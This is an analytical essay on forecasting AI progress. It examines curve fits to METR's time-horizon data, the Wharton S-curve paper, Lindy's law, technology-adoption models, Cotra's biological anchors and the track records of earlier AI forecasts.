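*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, and all four match the data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in September 2028. Two accelerating curves give November 2027 and January 2028, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches that level. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but adding the older models still left the fits too close to tell apart.

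The data therefore leave the choice of curve almost entirely to the forecaster's prior beliefs about AI.

### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tried to show that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models and put its turning point in June 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted their paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

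METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists original scores of 86 to 109 minutes for the leading models of April to July 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so a curve that turned at those scores in June 2025 would level off at roughly three to four hours.

The researchers also built a more complex model that divides AI's ability into base ability, which comes from ordinary training, and reasoning ability, which newer training methods added. Each follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies the two. Progress in the model stops once both level off, so the forecast assumes that no third component will emerge. The history of AI gives little support for that assumption, since reasoning was itself a late addition.

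They acknowledged the weaknesses. They tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them, which favours a model with more adjustable parameters, and they had no fair way to compare their errors with METR's. They also had not yet validated the decision to multiply the components. Although the paper's title makes a much stronger claim, they said they wanted to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

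| Model | Date METR published its score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the Wharton data | November 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) treats this as an immediate refutation. The refutation came slightly later, because METR did not publish scores for those models until 20 February. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 had been public since December, but its 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so it could not rule out a ceiling of three or four hours.

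METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of six to 98 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. METR then found a mistake in its calculations and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, but even the bottom of the new interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling that the S-curve implied.

One model is still weak evidence about a trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's scores are too noisy to show short-term changes. The confidence intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously better. A dataset that can't separate models released 15 months apart can't reliably locate a turning point eight months ago, nor can it show that growth has sped up in the last few months.

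METR's test also had an upper limit. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that scores above 16 hours were unreliable. If AI had levelled off at 20 hours that spring, METR would have struggled to tell. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November partly solved this problem and showed no slowdown. The proposed ceiling of a few hours for AI was wrong, but a ceiling at several months or years of work would not be visible yet.

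### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Scott Alexander responded to the Wharton paper and the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees with the slogan but denies that it helps anyone predict when growth will slow. United Nations demographers kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters expected year after year that solar installation would stop accelerating, but it kept accelerating.

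Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often people call a turning point too early. His advice on forecasting is more useful. He thinks it is best to understand the process behind the trend, as epidemiologists can when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. For anyone without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the default forecast is that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

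That figure comes from a simple formula:

chance of lasting *s* more years = years so far ÷ (years so far + *s*)

The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The reasoning is that someone who comes across a trend at a random moment is as likely to be in the first half of its life, when more time remains than has passed, as in the second half, when less remains. The median time remaining therefore equals the time so far.

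Alexander says the rule gives how long a trend lasts "on average", but his 22% chance of an end within two years is correct only if seven years is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. If seven years were the average, the same family of curves would give a 40% chance of an end within two years and a median of under three years.

The starting date matters just as much. Alexander says we should measure a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. Growth in time horizons sped up in 2024, as *METR Time Horizons* describes, so by his criterion we should probably measure from then.

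| Start of the clock | Years so far | Chance the trend ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the deep learning breakthrough | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, when growth sped up | 3 | 40% | 23% |

One of Alexander's own examples, the speed record for aircraft, provides a test of the rule. The record, excluding rocket planes, rose from 1903 until 1976 and has not changed since. In 1920, the rule would have predicted that the rise would end in 1937, 39 years too early. In 1970, it would have predicted 2037, 61 years too late, and given only an 8% chance that the rise would end by 1976. An engineer who knew the limits of jet engines could have made a much better forecast.

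The rule can be right on average over a trend's life but badly wrong at a given moment. It also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment. People usually start arguing about a trend after it has become impressive, which is probably later in its life than a random moment would be. The rule will therefore tend to overestimate how long the trend has left.

Even so, the rule provides a check on the early forecasts. AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in about 1.7 years at the recent pace, or 3.3 years at the pace before 2024. The rule gives the recent pace, counted from 2024, a 64% chance of lasting long enough, and the older pace, counted from 2019, a 68% chance. Someone who knew nothing about AI except this trend should therefore put the odds of it lasting long enough at about two in three. Some of the remaining third covers the possibility that growth speeds up,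 as it did in 2024.

Forecasters know more than that, including that growth in computing power will probably slow from around 2030. The rule doesn't account for this, and Alexander recommends it only to people who don't trust any explicit model.

### Adoption as contagion

Since the 1950s, economists have modeled the spread of technologies with the same equations used for the spread of viruses, though Pavón and Weeks contrast the two. Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn in 1957. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield explained such curves by imitation. Firms that have not adopted a machine learn about it from those that have, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows as fewer firms are left to adopt it.

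Frank Bass added people who adopt without copying anyone. In his 1969 model of sales of new consumer goods:

share of non-users who adopt each year = *p* + *q* × share who have already adopted

The coefficient *p* measures adoption by people who decide independently, and *q* measures imitation, which corresponds to infection in an epidemic. Across many products, researchers have found that *p* averages about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. With those values, a product reaches a tenth of its eventual users in a little over two years, half in six and a half years, and 90% in about 12 years.

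Mansfield found a similar pace among firms. He studied 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Half of the major firms took about eight years on average to adopt an innovation, with a range from under a year to 15 years.

If AI that can do whole jobs went on sale in 2030 and spread at Bass's average pace, half of its eventual users would have it by 2037 and 90% by 2042. On these models, adoption alone adds roughly a decade. A forecaster who expects such AI by 2030 but dates its main effects to the 2050s has to assume a slower process than the spread these models describe, such as the reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity.

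That has some basis, because the models count first use. A steel company in Mansfield's data counted as an adopter of a new type of oven once it installed one, even if the rest of its plant was old. Similarly, many people count as users of generative AI even though they use it only occasionally. The models also require a ceiling, the number of eventual users, and early sales are no better a guide to it than early cases are to the size of an epidemic.

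An S-shaped adoption curve can arise without contagion. Suppose firms never copy one another but differ in how much they would gain from a product, with most near the middle. If the product steadily gets cheaper or better, a few firms adopt early, most adopt within a fairly short period, and a few hold out, producing a curve that looks just like an epidemic's.

If firms adopt AI mainly by imitating others, adoption depends on how quickly they see others succeed, and better models speed it up only indirectly. If firms are instead waiting until AI is worth the cost, each improvement leads more of them to adopt it right away.

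Griliches's findings on hybrid corn fit the second explanation better. Iowa's farmers went from about 10% hybrid seed to 90% in roughly four years because the hybrids greatly raised their profits. Farmers in much of the South started later because seed companies had not yet bred varieties that suited their land, and they switched more slowly because they had less to gain. AI companies improve their products much faster than seed companies did, so the historical averages may overstate the delay where cost and quality are the main obstacles. The averages would be a better guide in heavily regulated work such as medicine or law.

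### What carries over from epidemics

Waiting for clear evidence is risky with both epidemics and AI, because a logistic curve becomes easy to distinguish from an exponential only near its halfway point, one doubling below the ceiling.

Epidemiologists also understand the mechanism behind their curves. They can measure *R* and estimate how many people are immune, so they can calculate roughly when cases will peak even before the curve begins to bend. AI researchers know that models generally improve with more computing power and data, but they can't calculate which jobs a model with ten times the computing power will be able to do, or when someone will invent another method as important as reasoning. An S-curve fitted to past scores therefore lacks the information that makes an epidemic forecast work.

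Another difference is that epidemics have a known ceiling. A disease can't infect more people than exist, and adoption is similarly limited by the number of firms and working hours, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on AI's ability. The shape of AI's growth also depends on the unit of measurement, a problem that doesn't arise when counting infections. Time horizons that double at regular intervals curve sharply upward when plotted in hours, but form a straight line on a scale where each doubling counts as one step. Fithian found that those steps aren't equally hard, so a scale based on difficulty would give a third shape.

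People also react to epidemics in ways that usually slow the spread. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Ebola could cause up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nothing changed. Governments, aid workers and local communities responded, and the whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The projection was useful partly because it alarmed people into preventing that outcome.

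Epidemics slow partly because people react to them, but the reaction to AI has so far mostly sped up its development, since each success attracts more money, chips and researchers. That could reverse if investors lost confidence or governments limited development, and curves fitted to past models can't show whether either will happen.

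## How earlier forecasts have fared

Enough time has passed to check some older forecasts against events. The best-known model to give a date in the 2050s is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft she published while at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when an AI project could afford the compute to train a transformative model.

### The biological anchors model

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She estimated that amount and how fast computing was getting cheaper, and used both to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

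Cotra began with the brain's computing power. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵. She multiplied it by ten because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She therefore estimated that a transformative AI model would need about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience.

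Cotra next estimated the model's size, measured by its parameters, the adjustable numbers a neural network learns in training. Networks in 2020 performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input, and she thought a model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

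Larger networks need more training data, and Cotra estimated how much from experiments with existing ones. Her biggest uncertainty was how long each data point would last. She called this the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) For predicting the next word it is about a second, but for learning a difficult new skill it might be years. The total is then:

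training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

With data points of 32 seconds and 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, for example, training takes about 10³² operations.

Cotra made six estimates. Three were for short, medium and long horizons, and three were based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. Epoch AI lists the typical result of each and the weight she gave it.

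| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Data points last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and data points last years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Data points last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
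| Long horizon | Data points last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

Cotra set the lifetime anchor 10,000 times higher than the 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs by age 32, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

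To turn these totals into dates, Cotra assumed three trends. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The resulting forecast gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

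### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's Bio Anchors model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He thinks she was right that AI would improve mainly through more compute and close on how fast spending and chip prices would change, but that her big mistake was about algorithms.

To estimate how fast algorithms would improve, Cotra relied mostly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019, researchers could match a 2012 image-recognition program called AlexNet with 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this estimate. According to Epoch AI's later measurements, algorithms have improved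 about threefold a year, which halves the compute needed every seven or eight months.

Her estimate of progress would have been too low even without the adjustment, because the halving every 16 months reported by her source is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Her source measured progress at matching AlexNet, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

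According to Alexander's comparison, Cotra expected compute, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Starting from there, compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 21 years (2041) at the rate Cotra expected, or in 11 years (2031) at the faster rate.

Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025, with her three trends combining to only about 2.5-fold a year. That slowdown has not happened so far. Her price and spending trends together imply that compute grows 1.9-fold a year, but the industry's new computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold, so Alexander may put slightly too much of the blame on algorithms. In 2022 Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by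 a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that error alone made her forecast two and a half years later.

John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting, because fixing one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast in 2020. But 2030 is itself a forecast, and the many people in the field who now expect something similar could also be wrong. Until someone trains a transformative model, nobody can know whether the anchors were roughly right or whether 2052 was wrong.

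David Schneider-Joseph raised a problem with the anchors in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so the estimate can't be measuring how far AI had come.

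An error in the anchor matters less because growth has been fast. If the anchor is a thousand times too low, correcting it delays the forecast date by three years when compute adjusted for algorithms grows 10.7-fold a year, compared with seven and a half years at 2.5-fold growth.

Another reader suggested that social pressure had helped shape Cotra's forecast, and that she would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little choice because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020. Both may be partly right, since Cotra herself chose to slow the trend down.

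Some of the criticism at the time was good. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two numbers, and that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends. If Cotra had entered a range for algorithmic progress, she would probably have given transformative AI before 2030 more than an 8% chance. Karnofsky defended the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and it has held up better as a bound than as a precise forecast. The 2050s remain perfectly possible as a rough latest date for AI built by scaling up the methods of 2020.

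In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, up from 15%. She did so partly in response to AI progress and partly because she had decided that AI which automated most AI research would be enough, an easier target than the one in her report. In March 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

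### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested a much larger group of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had them make predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. They made their final forecasts by 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

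Rose Hadshar and the institute reported forecasts for AI. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Another was when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Specialists in AI |
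|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Median date for the four-part test | 2060 | 2046 |

Only five specialists answered the Bostrom question and only nine answered the other, so their figures are uncertain. The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or have a comparable impact.

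Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' other predictions, about trends such as spending on AI training, into Cotra's model. This lowered the model's estimate of the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. The superforecasters' predictions were more conservative than Cotra's inputs, which themselves proved too conservative.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome on each of four measures of AI progress.

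| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are not independent, because they all stem from the same advances in language models. Anyone who misjudged those models in 2022 was likely to get all four forecasts wrong.

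Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Although the forecasters underestimated progress in software, they overestimated progress in industrial technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. These errors are relevant to AI forecasts that depend on robots and power stations.

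### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he reviewed his own and other people's forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
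| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
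| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

In December 2024, the researchers expected this to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Todd's forecast was little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Most of the figures that can be compared with other sources hold up, with some qualifications. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median forecast for time horizons was 3 hours. METR's May figure was above that but just short of the slightly higher medians of the experts and superforecasters. Given METR's November results, AI has almost certainly passed those too. The revenue forecast was clearly too low, because Anthropic alone was taking in $81 billion a year by the end of October.

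Todd also wrote that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated the pace at about 65% for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The result depends on how they combine the predictions, since counting each one separately instead of grouping them by type gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Even at 65%, the scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

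The strongest evidence against Todd's conclusion is a survey that asked people to forecast AI's 2025 scores on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Epoch AI judged most of the other median forecasts close too, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. A later correction to the results added another sizeable miss, on a test of simple computer use where forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. So forecasters can do well a year ahead, but their large errors were again underestimates.

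In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast dates for 32 milestones. In a 2023 Asterisk article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared those forecasts with what had happened and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace about right. The errors Todd describes may therefore come mainly from the past few years, when progress sped up.

That fits his explanation of his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's January guess of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was a similar compromise. Extending the trend from 2025 alone would have given her 54 hours, much closer to the working week that METR reported in November. Relying on the most recent year would have improved his forecasts and hers, but it would do badly in the first year of a slowdown.

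Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. The list of their failed predictions suggests they are less accurate than that.

### Predictions that came too early

Optimists about AI have been wrong for much longer than sceptics have. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

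Simon and Minsky had seen programs prove simple theorems and assumed that everyday abilities would follow. Sceptics suspect today's optimists of the same mistake, but these optimists can point to a long record of measured progress and to working systems that millions of people pay for, neither of which Simon had. His failed forecast is a good reason to distrust confident dates based on a few impressive demonstrations, but it is little help in judging whether a trend that has already lasted seven years will last another three.

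Some recent predictions have failed as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent ones, of which five had been settled by August:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 failed.
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025 failed.
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed.
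- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 failed.
- The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true.

One success in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general, because the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing claims and five is a tiny sample. Some misses were also much bigger than others. Amodei's forecast was too early, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, whereas Hinton's forecast is already five years overdue.

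Sceptics have also made specific predictions that failed. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions* records a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor that AI would still be unable to solve some easy word puzzle in 2025. Taylor marked it false and admitted underestimating language models.

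### Forecasts of economic effects

Three of the four failures on that list are about the use of AI at work, and the one success is about AI's performance on a test. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar divide in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

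The forecasts about AI's effects that have been settled so far point in different directions.

| Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | More radiologists than before | Far too fast |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Judged not to have happened | Too fast |
| Metaculus tournament: economic indicators | Somewhat below the forecasts | Slightly too fast |
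| Most forecasters: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Passed by July | Too slow |
| Todd and most others: no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | No large effect | Right |

People are buying and using AI faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that it would not yet have changed jobs or growth across the economy by much, but they deserve only modest credit for this. Someone who predicts every year that the economy will carry on as usual will be right until the change comes, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 could also have predicted little effect on GDP in 2026.

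Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which is good evidence that their dates for AI's abilities are too late but much weaker evidence about their dates for a transformed economy. The 2022 tournament shows this difference most clearly. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, but less than a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by then. Experts gave 85% and 19%. So about a quarter of the superforecasters' doubt about explosive growth came from doubt that AGI would arrive by 2100, and the rest came from doubt about its effect on the economy, which means they could become certain of AGI and still think such growth unlikely.

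The benchmark errors also don't translate directly into a number of years. People build benchmarks for skills that AI seems likely to learn soon, and companies then train for them, so these skills tend to improve faster than the others a job requires. But Cotra used similar reasoning in 2020 to discount the measured progress in algorithms, and it made her forecast worse. A forecaster who now discounts AI's results in mathematics and programming needs separate evidence that other work is lagging, such as Epoch AI's tests on its own employees' tasks.

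Revisions to forecasts also suggest that AI abilities have advanced faster than expected. Erdil and Patel have brought their dates forward, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved theirs 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027 after a period of later estimates. None of these changes was a response to an observed economic transformation. The tournament's next questions, which include labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of US GDP, will be settled in 2030.
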